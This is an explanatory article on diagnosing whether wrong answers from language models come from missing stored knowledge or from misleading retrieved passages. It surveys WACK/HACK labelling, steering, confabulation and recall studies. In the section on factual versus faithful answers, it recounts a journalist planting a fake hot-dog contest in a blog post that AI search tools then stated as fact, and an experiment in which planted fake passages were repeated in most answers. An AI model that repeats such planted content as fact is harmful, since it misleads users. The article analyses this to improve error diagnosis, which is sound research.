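# Telling apart hallucinations caused by missing model knowledge and by misleading context in question answering

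## Missing knowledge and misleading context as causes of wrong answers

A language model can answer a factual question using facts stored in its weights during training or facts in passages that a search system has added to the prompt. An answer can therefore be wrong because the weights did not supply the fact or because a passage misled the model, and the wording of the answer rarely shows which of these happened.

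*Parametric knowledge* is the set of facts a model can draw from its weights (also called parameters) without help from text in the prompt. The *context* is the set of passages that accompany the question. A *hallucination*, in the simplest sense, is a factually wrong answer that a model states as if it were true, though researchers disagree on the definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They separate hallucination from *expressed uncertainty*, in which the model declines to answer or warns that it may be wrong, because such a reply gives the reader a cue to check. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, so a model that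 repeats a falsehood from its training data is not hallucinating by their definition.

### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could add next, adds one, and starts again. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the passages and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer that already exists. The probability of a whole answer is then the product of the steps:

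$$p(y \mid x, r) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, r)$$

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose a model is asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "1986" and 0.3 to "1987" (invented numbers). Greedy decoding prints 1986 every time, while sampling prints 1987 in about three runs out of ten.

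Many detection methods treat a low probability, or a wide spread of sampled answers, as a warning sign. But either can reflect *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, or *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from a question that allows several answers, such as "Who has played Hamlet?" Researchers often grade a warning score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

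Some methods instead use the model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that it computes on the way to each token, one list per layer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these hidden states. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use a probe whose simplest form is $p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and a learned constant $b$, and converts the sum into the probability that the answer came from the model's weights and not from the passages. A probe that works shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

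*Closed-book question answering* means answering without any passages, so the model has to rely on facts stored in its weights. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the alternative, *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had a retriever, which searched 21 million chunks of Wikipedia for those that best matched the question, and a generator, a 400-million-parameter model that read those chunks together with the question. It answered 44.5% of a standard set of questions correctly, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model, which had 11 billion parameters. When facts change, an operator can also replace the collection of passages without retraining anything.

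However, models with retrieval still use knowledge stored in their weights. When none of the retrieved chunks contained the right answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly. Because a single answer can draw on both the weights and the retrieved text, it is hard to tell which one caused an error.

### One wrong date, two possible causes

The museum question is a real case, reported in the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of its search results, gave the year as 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to three pages: a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that contained both years.

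Perhaps the model's weights held no date, or the wrong one, and it would have answered 1987 even without the pages. That would be a *knowledge-gap error*, a wrong answer given because the model's parametric knowledge did not supply the right one. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing hallucinations, divides such errors into those caused by missing knowledge and those caused by stored knowledge that is incorrect or out of date.

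Or perhaps the model would have correctly answered 1986 from its weights alone, and the stray 1987 on the Wikipedia page changed its answer. That would be a *context-induced error*, a wrong answer that the model would not have given without the passages. Passages that point to a wrong answer are *misleading context*, whether they are false, outdated, irrelevant or easy to misread. The disagreement between the page's 1987 and the weights' 1986 is a *knowledge conflict*. Such a conflict doesn't always lead to an error, since the passage is often right.

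Missing knowledge and misleading context could each produce the same wrong year, and the published details of the case fit either explanation. They also fit a mixture, in which a model that doesn't know the date takes a wrong one from the context.

### Factual and faithful

Two further terms describe an answer without any reference to its cause. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call a claim *factual* if established knowledge supports it and *faithful* if the retrieved passages entail it. An answer can have either property without the other. With the museum question the four combinations look like this:

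| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | The page gives 1986; the model answers 1986 | The page gives no date; the model answers 1986 |
| **Not factual** | The page gives 1987; the model answers 1987 | The page gives 1986; the model answers 1987 |

True but unfaithful answers are common. The AI startup Oumi, which ran the analysis behind the newspaper report, found that about 91% of the overviews it could assess contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. This standard was strict because every claim in an overview had to be supported, including claims that nobody had asked about. Fadeeva and colleagues found a similar gap in long answers from a small Llama model, where 91% of the claims were true and 37% were faithful. Their prompt had asked for equal parts context and the model's own knowledge, which explains some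 of the gap. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a separate term, "grounding violation", for an answer that the system's documents don't support, whether or not the answer is correct.

For an answer that is neither true nor faithful, the newspaper has the case of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. Google's overview linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Ma among its inductees, and reported that there was no record of the induction. (Oumi cautions that outsiders cannot be sure exactly which text Google's model received.)

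The remaining combination, an answer that is faithful to its context but false, is the one that causes confusion. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and put himself in first place. A day later Google was citing the victory as fact, and in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* Germain recalls that ChatGPT did the same. The models can hardly have learned of an invented contest in training. The false answer came from the blog post and matched it, so the error was context-induced even though the answer was faithful.

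A faithfulness error is a mismatch between the answer and the passages, while a context-induced error is a wrong answer caused by misleading context. A faithfulness error need not be context-induced. If the passages give no date and the model answers 1987 from its weights, for example, the answer is unfaithful, but the passages did not cause the mistake.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models produced 2,350 answers with a fake passage in the prompt. The models repeated the false name that the experimenters had planted in 59.6% of the answers, gave some other wrong answer in 36.2%, and gave the right answer from memory in 4.3%. A tool that checks answers against the passage would accept the planted names and flag the right answers. The paper applies the word "hallucination" only to the other wrong answers, not to the repeated false names.

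The literature often conflates the two ideas. Brink and colleagues divide hallucinations into faithfulness violations, where the model misuses the context, and factuality violations, where the error lies in its internal knowledge. Germain's hot dogs do not fit neatly into either category. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish the terms more carefully, but their method assumes that an unfaithful claim originates in the model's internal knowledge. That is a sensible default, though a distracting passage can also lead a model to a wrong answer that appears nowhere in the passage. Their own measurements show that detecting unfaithful claims is very different from detecting wrong answers. On the small Llama model, a score for how well the passages support a claim had an AUROC of 0.856 for detecting unfaithful claims, but only 0.57 to 0.68 for detecting wrong answers on four sets of short questions.

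### Why the cause matters

Retrieval or training can fill a knowledge gap. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested models on 14,000 questions about people, places and works of varying fame. On the 4,000 most obscure, GPT-3, then one of the largest models, got 19% right and a far smaller model got 15%, so size helped little. Retrieval helped much more. With one Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, a 2.7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on those questions. As an example of training, *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes an add-on memory that learns from the predictions a model makes when it can read retrieved evidence, so that later questions need no search.

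When retrieved passages cause the wrong answers, retrieving more of them may not help. The operator needs to filter the passages, skip retrieval where it does harm, or use a model that interprets them more accurately. Mallen and colleagues retrieved passages only for questions about obscure subjects, where the model's stored knowledge was weak. They reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best policy that treated all questions alike.

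A model can also answer wrongly because it fails to produce a fact it has learned, in which case a different prompt or more reasoning may be enough. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), rewording the request so that it ended in "is" raised accuracy on facts a model had already learned from zero to 95%.

Researchers do not always check the cause of an error before proposing a remedy. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% of the 91 papers concluded that a model needed external knowledge, and most of those had never tested whether the error went away under another wording, instruction or decoding setting. The wrong remedy can also do harm. Wu and colleagues warn that injecting new knowledge indiscriminately can make a model forget what it already knew.

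### What an attribution claims

Attributing an error to a cause means claiming that the model would have answered differently under other conditions. Suppose a model reads a page and answers 1987 when the correct answer is 1986. If the page caused the error, the model would not have answered 1987 with a different page or no page. If missing knowledge caused it, the model would have answered 1986 had its weights supplied that year.

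Anyone with access to the model can test the claim about the page, because passages are easy to take out. Mallen and colleagues put their questions to GPT-3 with and without a retrieved paragraph:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong without it** | 17% | 49% |

Overall accuracy rose by 7 points because retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and made 10% wrong. That 10% are the clearest context-induced errors, and the retrieved text explains them fairly well, since it contained the right answer in only 14% of those cases, compared with 42% overall. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) expresses this loss as a rate by dividing the number of answers that retrieval made wrong by the number that were right without it. For GPT-3 here, that is 10 out of 34, or about 29%. The 49% that were wrong both with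 and without retrieval are harder to interpret, because the paragraph may have changed nothing or replaced one wrong answer with another.

Even this test depends on what "different passages" means, because removing a passage can give a different result from replacing it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages. Given three true passages on unrelated subjects, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The instructions also differed, because the model with passages was told to answer only from the context, which makes no sense when there is no context. Answers can also vary by chance, and according to the Miami Herald report, Google's system can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. It is therefore safer to claim only that the passages made the wrong answer more likely.

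The claim about knowledge can't be tested as directly, because nobody can add or remove a single fact without changing something else in the model. Brink and colleagues note that no single parameter encodes a fact; recall emerges from activity across the network. Training a model on a new fact disturbs related ones, and even the add-on memory in *From Lookups to Lessons* makes some previously correct answers wrong, though 21% fewer than a rival method does.

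Nobody can verify from outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge, as Kim and colleagues concede, so researchers use indirect methods. Wu and colleagues wrote questions from descriptions of invented entities, and from news reports and paper abstracts that appeared between March and November 2025, after training had ended for most of the models they tested. The models almost certainly lack this knowledge, but this method compares different questions, whereas the passage test compares two runs of the same question. It also doesn't help with an ordinary fact like the museum's opening date, which a model may well have seen in training. An outsider can also ask the same question in other words. One correct reply proves that the model could recall the fact, but even after several wrong replies, another wording might still have worked.

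## Testing whether the model knows the answer by asking it repeatedly

One way to estimate what a model knows is to ask it the question several times without the passages and count the right answers. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) turned this into a labelling procedure called WACK, for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge". In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) kept the core of WACK, added more natural prompts and a measure of certainty, and tried to check the labels by altering the models' hidden states.

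Both papers treat any answer that differs from the dataset's reference answer as a hallucination. They label it HK- if the model seems to lack the knowledge, and HK+ if the model errs despite having it. HK- is meant to identify knowledge-gap errors. HK+ doesn't exactly match any of the causes described so far, because a slightly different prompt can produce it without a misleading passage.

### Six answers to each question

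Simhi and colleagues used about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and about 23,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. All the answers were at most five tokens long. The team tested three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

Each prompt begins with three solved examples (the capital of France, say, with the answer "Paris") and ends with the test question. The model answers six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a *temperature* of 0.5. Temperature, $T$, controls how far sampling strays from the most probable token. It replaces each token's probability $p_i$ with

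$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives 1986 a probability of 0.6, 1987 a probability of 0.3 and some third year 0.1, the new values are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The samples therefore stay fairly close to the greedy answer.

An answer counts as right only if it contains the reference answer word for word. If all six are right, the model knows the answer. If none is, the question gets the label HK-. Simhi and colleagues set aside everything in between. (This is a stricter standard for knowledge than that of Kim and colleagues, who accept a single correct reply to any rewording.) The results, as percentages of questions, were:

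| | TriviaQA: 6 right | 1 to 5 right | 0 right | Natural Questions: 6 right | 1 to 5 right | 0 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 66.0 | 3.4 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 4.8 | 64.4 |
| **Gemma** | 67.1 | 3.8 | 29.1 | 34.5 | 5.3 | 60.1 |
| **Mistral** | 64.6 | 3.6 | 31.8 | 31.1 | 4.7 | 64.2 |

The middle group is small, probably in part because of the low temperature. WACK's sampling test follows the one in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which divides known facts more finely, into "HighlyKnown", "MaybeKnown" and "WeaklyKnown". Keeping only the extremes gives cleaner groups to compare, but it leaves facts that the model only partly knows unclassified.

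The labels are fairly stable, though a stable label can still be wrong. Simhi and colleagues varied the temperature, number of samples, answer length and solved examples on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Two set-ups gave the same label 92–94% of the time on average, but agreement fell to about 80% when the prompt had no solved examples.

A model might give the right answer all six times because it guessed well. Llama, for example, names the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, which a model could guess from knowing that polar bears live there. Bad luck might also explain six wrong answers. If the greedy answer is wrong and each of the five samples has a one-in-five chance of being right, all five will miss about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and the question will get the label HK-. The word-for-word match can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, and asking again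 doesn't help if the model uses that form every time. Simhi and colleagues read 40 supposed hallucinations and found one that was essentially correct.

### Making a model err on questions it knows

The second step uses only the questions that a model answered correctly six times. The experimenters add new text at the start of the prompt, cut the solved examples from three to one, and take a single greedy answer. If the model no longer gives the right answer, the error is HK+. The table gives the range of HK+ errors across the three models, as a percentage of the questions each model knew.

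| Setting | Text before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truthful** | One of ten instructions to be accurate | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| **Persona** | One of ten requests for help in a character's voice, such as a nervous grandmother's | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
| **Alice-Bob** | A story about two students taking a hard test | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |
| **Realistic** (*HACK* only) | One of ten ordinary requests or instructions | 3.7–5.2 | 7.1–10.6 |
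| **Snowballing** (WACK only) | Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 |

The Truthful results are the most surprising, because nothing in these prompts points towards a wrong answer. Llama changed its answer for Greenland from "Polar bear" to "Arctic fox" after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate". After a similar request, Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. However, some of the errors may come from the loss of two solved examples rather than from the added sentence.

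The other settings are less neutral. In the Alice-Bob story, Bob, the weaker student, has to answer. Two correct answers out of four are enough to pass, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. The text also contains deliberate typos. Snowballing goes further by putting false statements in the prompt, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. It works much like misleading context, and it produced the most errors for every model on both datasets.

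*HACK* drops Snowballing and adds the Realistic setting, to show that ordinary requests such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?" also cause errors. Four graduate students rated a sample of the Realistic prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The prompts averaged 2.56, so they are only moderately neutral. Jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, averaged 3.60. The full set of 56 Realistic prompts includes the Alice-Bob story.

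None of these experiments used retrieved passages, which Simhi and colleagues leave to later work. But the first step can still be used with them. If a model gives the right answer six times out of six without a passage and a wrong one with it, missing knowledge is a poor explanation. In the second step, even the harmless Truthful prompts led models to give wrong answers to 4–12% of the questions they knew. Some errors that appear when a passage is added may therefore come from the change of prompt rather than the passage's content.

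### Checking the labels by steering

To get evidence beyond the answers themselves, Simhi and colleagues used *activation steering*, which pushes a model's hidden states in a chosen direction while it is answering. They recorded the hidden states at the last token of each answer, then averaged them over right answers ($F$) and over wrong answers ($H$). The difference $F - H$ points from a typical wrong answer towards a typical right one. They then added a multiple of it to the hidden state $E$ for each new question:

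$$E' = E + \alpha (F - H), \qquad \alpha = 5$$

They made this change in the 48 attention heads whose states best separated right answers from wrong ones. Attention heads are the units through which a model draws information from earlier tokens. HK+ and HK- errors each had their own $H$, and so their own direction. The test questions were separate from those used to compute the directions.

The check's reasoning is sound, though limited. Steering applies the same push to every question, so the push cannot contain the answer to a particular one, such as the name of Greenland's national animal. If steering corrects an answer, and not by luck, the fact must have come from the model's weights. Steering should therefore correct HK+ errors but not HK- errors.

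The paper's headline result is that steering corrected up to 22% of HK+ errors and fewer than 8% of HK- errors. The detailed results vary with the model and the prompt setting:

| | HK+ errors corrected | HK- errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** | 13.4–21.2% | 4.7–7.5% |
| **Natural Questions** | 7.3–23.2% | 2.2–6.9% |

Steering sometimes corrects HK+ errors only slightly more often than HK- errors. For Gemma on Natural Questions with the Alice-Bob prompt, it corrected 7.3% of HK+ errors and 4.9% of HK- errors. It also made up to 7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

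These results mostly support the HK+ label, which was already in little doubt because the model had answered every HK+ question correctly six times. The HK- label is more doubtful, and steering is a weak test of it. Even in its best case, steering failed on 77% of the HK+ errors, so its failure on an HK- error is poor evidence that the fact is missing.

Steering results allow a rough estimate of how many HK- questions have answers the model knows. With the Realistic prompts on TriviaQA, steering corrected 21.2% of Gemma's HK+ errors and 4.7% of its HK- errors. If steering worked equally well on every fact the model knows, and never by luck, the model would know the answers to about 22% of the HK- questions (4.7 divided by 21.2). The true share could be higher, since answers the model never gives in six attempts are presumably harder to elicit, or lower, since some corrections may be lucky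 guesses.

The check is also partly circular. The procedure selects HK+ questions because the model answers them easily under a slightly different prompt, so almost any change to the prompt might restore the right answer. In the WACK paper, Simhi and colleagues added a sentence asking for answers that are "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9–51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model, dataset and setting, but only 0.8–3.2% of HK- errors. In the Truthful setting it corrected 17–34% of HK+ errors, even though the prompts that preceded those errors were paraphrases of nearly the same request. This suggests that many HK+ answers are unstable, and that a second change to the prompt can reverse the effect of the first.

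A similar objection applies to Kim and colleagues, who define one class of errors as those that persist when the prompt is reworded, and then report that these errors are hard to repair. They reply that the repair methods they tested used only the original prompt, not the rewordings or the labels. The steering check lacks this separation because Simhi and colleagues used the labels to choose the examples for each $H$.

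So the steering results agree with the labels and show that HK+ answers are easier to recover than HK- answers, but they don't establish that HK- means the model lacks the knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give a more direct reason to doubt that interpretation in *Inside-Out*. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, using instruction-tuned models from the same three families. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet when the researchers supplied it, a probe on the model's hidden states ranked it above every wrong one. A test with six attempts would almost certainly have labelled these questions HK-. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *HACK*.

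### Confident errors despite knowledge

HK+ errors would be easier to catch if the model's own probabilities gave them away. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that they often do not, and *HACK* makes certainty a second axis, with the labels HC+ and HC- for hallucinations of high and low certainty. The two axes give four classes:

| | High certainty (HC+) | Low certainty (HC-) |
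|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge (HK+)** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Lacks the knowledge (HK-)** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The class names can mislead because certainty here is computed from the model's token probabilities or from repeated samples, not from the wording of its answers. An answer in the "hedging" class has low certainty but may contain no hedge.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which reflects how widely the meanings of sampled answers are spread. Each measure needs a cut-off between certain and uncertain. If $C$ is the certainty score, they chose the value $t$ that minimises the total number of misfits:

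$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left( \#\{\text{wrong answers with } C > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with } C < t\} \right)$$

They computed the cut-off on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural mix, in which right answers are far more common, the cut-off was lower and more errors counted as confident, so using equal numbers made their claim harder to support.

By this standard, 9–43% of HK+ errors (errors on questions the model had shown it could answer) were confident. Each percentage is an average over seven groups of Realistic prompts. By the first-token measure, 39.6% of Mistral's HK+ errors on Natural Questions were confident. Since HK+ errors affected about 9% of the questions Mistral knew, confident errors would affect about 4% of them. This estimate is rough because the certainty experiments started from a larger pool of questions and used stricter filters. Those filters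 removed 10–45% of the apparent hallucinations, partly because instruction-tuned models often gave the right answer in slightly different words.

Confident errors also recur across prompts more than random noise would explain. On Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of confident HK+ errors that a model made under different prompts, measuring overlap by Jaccard similarity (the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either). The average overlap was 13–41%, depending on the model and the certainty measure, against 4–14% for randomly chosen HK+ errors.

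Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to make models more certain of their HK+ errors. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's HK+ errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the smaller 9-billion-parameter version. A detector that flags low-certainty answers will miss such errors, and the absence of a flag doesn't indicate whether the model had the knowledge.

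### Why each model needs its own labels

Whether a question counts as known or unknown depends on the model. Between any two of the three models, the sets of known questions had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. A list of "unknown" questions made with Llama would therefore mislabel many questions for Gemma.

The models differ much more in where they make HK+ errors. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models' HK+ errors on questions that both models knew, under the same prompt setting. The similarity was only 0.09–0.16, though this is still higher than chance. If two models each erred independently on 10% of the shared questions, the expected similarity would be about 0.05. Some questions seem to be error-prone for more than one model, but most HK+ errors occur in only one model of the pair.

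Even within one model, HK+ errors under two different prompt settings had a similarity of only 0.29–0.47. An HK+ label therefore applies only to a specific combination of model, question and prompt, so a new version of the model needs new labels.

This matters when training a tool to detect such errors. A common shortcut is to pair each question with its right answer and an invented wrong one, and to use the same pairs for every model. In the WACK experiments, probes trained this way were always worse at spotting HK+ errors than probes trained on the model's own answers. This was true even for Mistral, which had generated the invented answers. Model-specific labels can be made on modest hardware. Producing all the datasets and results for *HACK* took two to four weeks on a single graphics processor.

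## Telling an absent fact from one the model fails to recall

A model that gets a question wrong six times in a row may never have stored the fact in its weights (a failure of *encoding*), or it may have stored the fact but failed to produce it when asked (a failure of *recall*).

Two tests from 2026 try to separate facts the model lacks from facts it fails to recall, using only the model's answers. Kim and colleagues reword the question and check whether the model answers any version correctly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues give the model the text in which the fact probably appeared during training and check whether it can complete the sentence.

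### Asking in other words

Kim and colleagues call a wrong answer a *semantic illusion* if the model gets the question right under at least one equivalent prompt. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah. A *confabulation* is an error that persists under every prompt with no sign of doubt. In medicine, the word describes false memories that fill a gap, often after brain damage. If no prompt produces the right answer but the model declines or hedges at least once, the label is *expressed uncertainty*.

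For the formal definition, let $c_0$ be the original prompt, $\mathcal{V}(Q)$ the set of alternative prompts for question $Q$, and $r(c)$ the model's reply to prompt $c$. If $r(c_0)$ is right, there is no error to label. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Semantic illusion:} \quad & \exists c : \mathrm{correct}(r(c)) = 1 \\
\text{Expressed uncertainty:} \quad & \forall c : \mathrm{correct}(r(c)) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \exists c : \mathrm{unc}(r(c)) = 1 \\
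\text{Confabulation:} \quad & \forall c : \mathrm{correct}(r(c)) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{unc}(r(c)) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

$\exists c$ means "for at least one prompt" and $\forall c$ means "for every prompt", including the original. The function $\mathrm{unc}$ is 1 when the reply expresses uncertainty.

The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The team wrote each question in 30 different ways and combined these rewordings with several instructions (such as "Return a concise answer only") and five decoding settings. Testing more prompts can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because one correct answer is enough to rule out confabulation. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper bound on how often the model confidently errs about facts it cannot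 retrieve.

Ten rewordings work nearly as well as 30 for labelling. Kim and colleagues drew smaller sets from the pool of 30 and compared the resulting labels with those from the full pool. With ten rewordings, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, reached about 0.8. They recommend using ten, with greedy or low-temperature decoding. The decoding settings had little effect on the labels, which agreed 85% of the time for Llama even though its replies had identical wording only 34% of the time. Some of the agreement between the smaller sets and the full pool is inevitable, because each smaller set is part of that pool. The comparison also doesn't test whether a different kind of prompt would succeed where all 30 rewordings failed.

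When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. The team then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Semantic illusions rose to 64%, confabulations fell to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

The share of errors with no right answer under any prompt barely changed, from 38% to 36%, so the invitation mainly changed how that group split between confabulation and expressed uncertainty. A single "I don't know" among many confident wrong answers is also enough to remove a question from the confabulations, so the 4% makes the models look readier to admit ignorance than they are. For finding missing knowledge, confabulation and expressed uncertainty should be counted together.

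### Detection and repair by type of error

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of them rely on some estimate of uncertainty, and their average results were:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors missed, answer-only labels** | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| **Errors missed, labels with the invitation** | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
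| **Detected errors corrected, answer-only labels** | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| **Detected errors corrected, labels with the invitation** | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The average miss rate rose from 34.2% to 50.4% because the invitation to decline changed which questions counted as confabulations. Only the few that the model still answered confidently when it could have declined remained. The detectors themselves did not get worse, since they were given only the original questions. Miss rates varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

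The detectors did best on replies that expressed uncertainty, where readers often need them least. Detectors that used a reply's wording were the worst at finding confabulations, which contain no hedges to detect. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used hidden states were the best at finding confabulations.

Confabulations were also hard to correct. Methods that intervened during generation or revised the answer afterwards corrected almost none. Methods that added external knowledge corrected about 20%, which is low if the model needs only the missing fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often lacks that fact. An error that remains after retrieval may therefore still come from a knowledge gap.

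The team also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the new labels. Nineteen chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it as one of the most important dimensions for classifying hallucinations, more than chose any other. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers neglect these distinctions even though they consider them important.

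### Completing the source text

Failing any number of reworded questions can't prove that a model lacks a fact, so Calderon and colleagues also test whether the fact is encoded by making recall as easy as possible. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One fact comes from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, the experimenters give the model the article's text up to "along with bassist" and let it continue. The right continuation is "Bobby Paterson", a name that doesn't appear earlier in the text. A second encoding task uses the same text but ends with a question about the bassist. To test recall, the experimenters remove the article and ask for the bassist's name in two wordings (the *direct* questions) and for the band Bobby Paterson helped to form in two more (the *reverse* questions). The other four questions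 are multiple-choice versions of these.

The model answers each question eight times at a temperature of 1, and another model grades the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are right and $i_q$ are wrong, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Let $\mathcal{E}_f$ be the two encoding tasks for a fact $f$, and $\mathcal{Q}_f$ the four recall questions. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
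\text{the model encodes } f \text{ if} \quad & \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f : g(q) > 0.5 \\
\text{the model knows } f \text{ if} \quad & \forall q \in \mathcal{Q}_f : g(q) > 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

A model counts as encoding a fact if it gets more than half of its answers right on either encoding task, and as knowing the fact if it gets more than half right on each of the four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues test recall both with and without reasoning, the text a model generates before answering (they call it "thinking"). They test encoding only without reasoning, so that the model cannot work out a fact it has not stored.

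The combinations give five profiles. The table shows how common each was in four of the 13 models, as a percentage of facts:

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct recall** | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| **Recall with thinking** | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| **Recall failure** | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
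| **Encoding failure** | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| **Inference without encoding** | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that reasoning models could not recall directly. For GPT-5, it recovered 21.5 of the missing 33.7 percentage points, or 64%. GPT-5.2, although newer, encoded fewer facts than GPT-5, at 92%.

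In the strongest models, recall failures far outnumber encoding failures, but the smallest Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts. Missing knowledge is therefore still the most likely explanation for most of its errors.

Failed recall can also explain errors about obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Mallen and colleagues found that the models of 2022 did badly on obscure subjects without retrieval, and failed recall, as well as missing facts, may explain those errors.

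### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but knows it only if it passes all four of the others. This difference alone would create a gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. If all six tasks were equally hard and a model passed each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts ($1 - 0.1^2$) and know only 66% ($0.9^4$), even though the article text made no difference.

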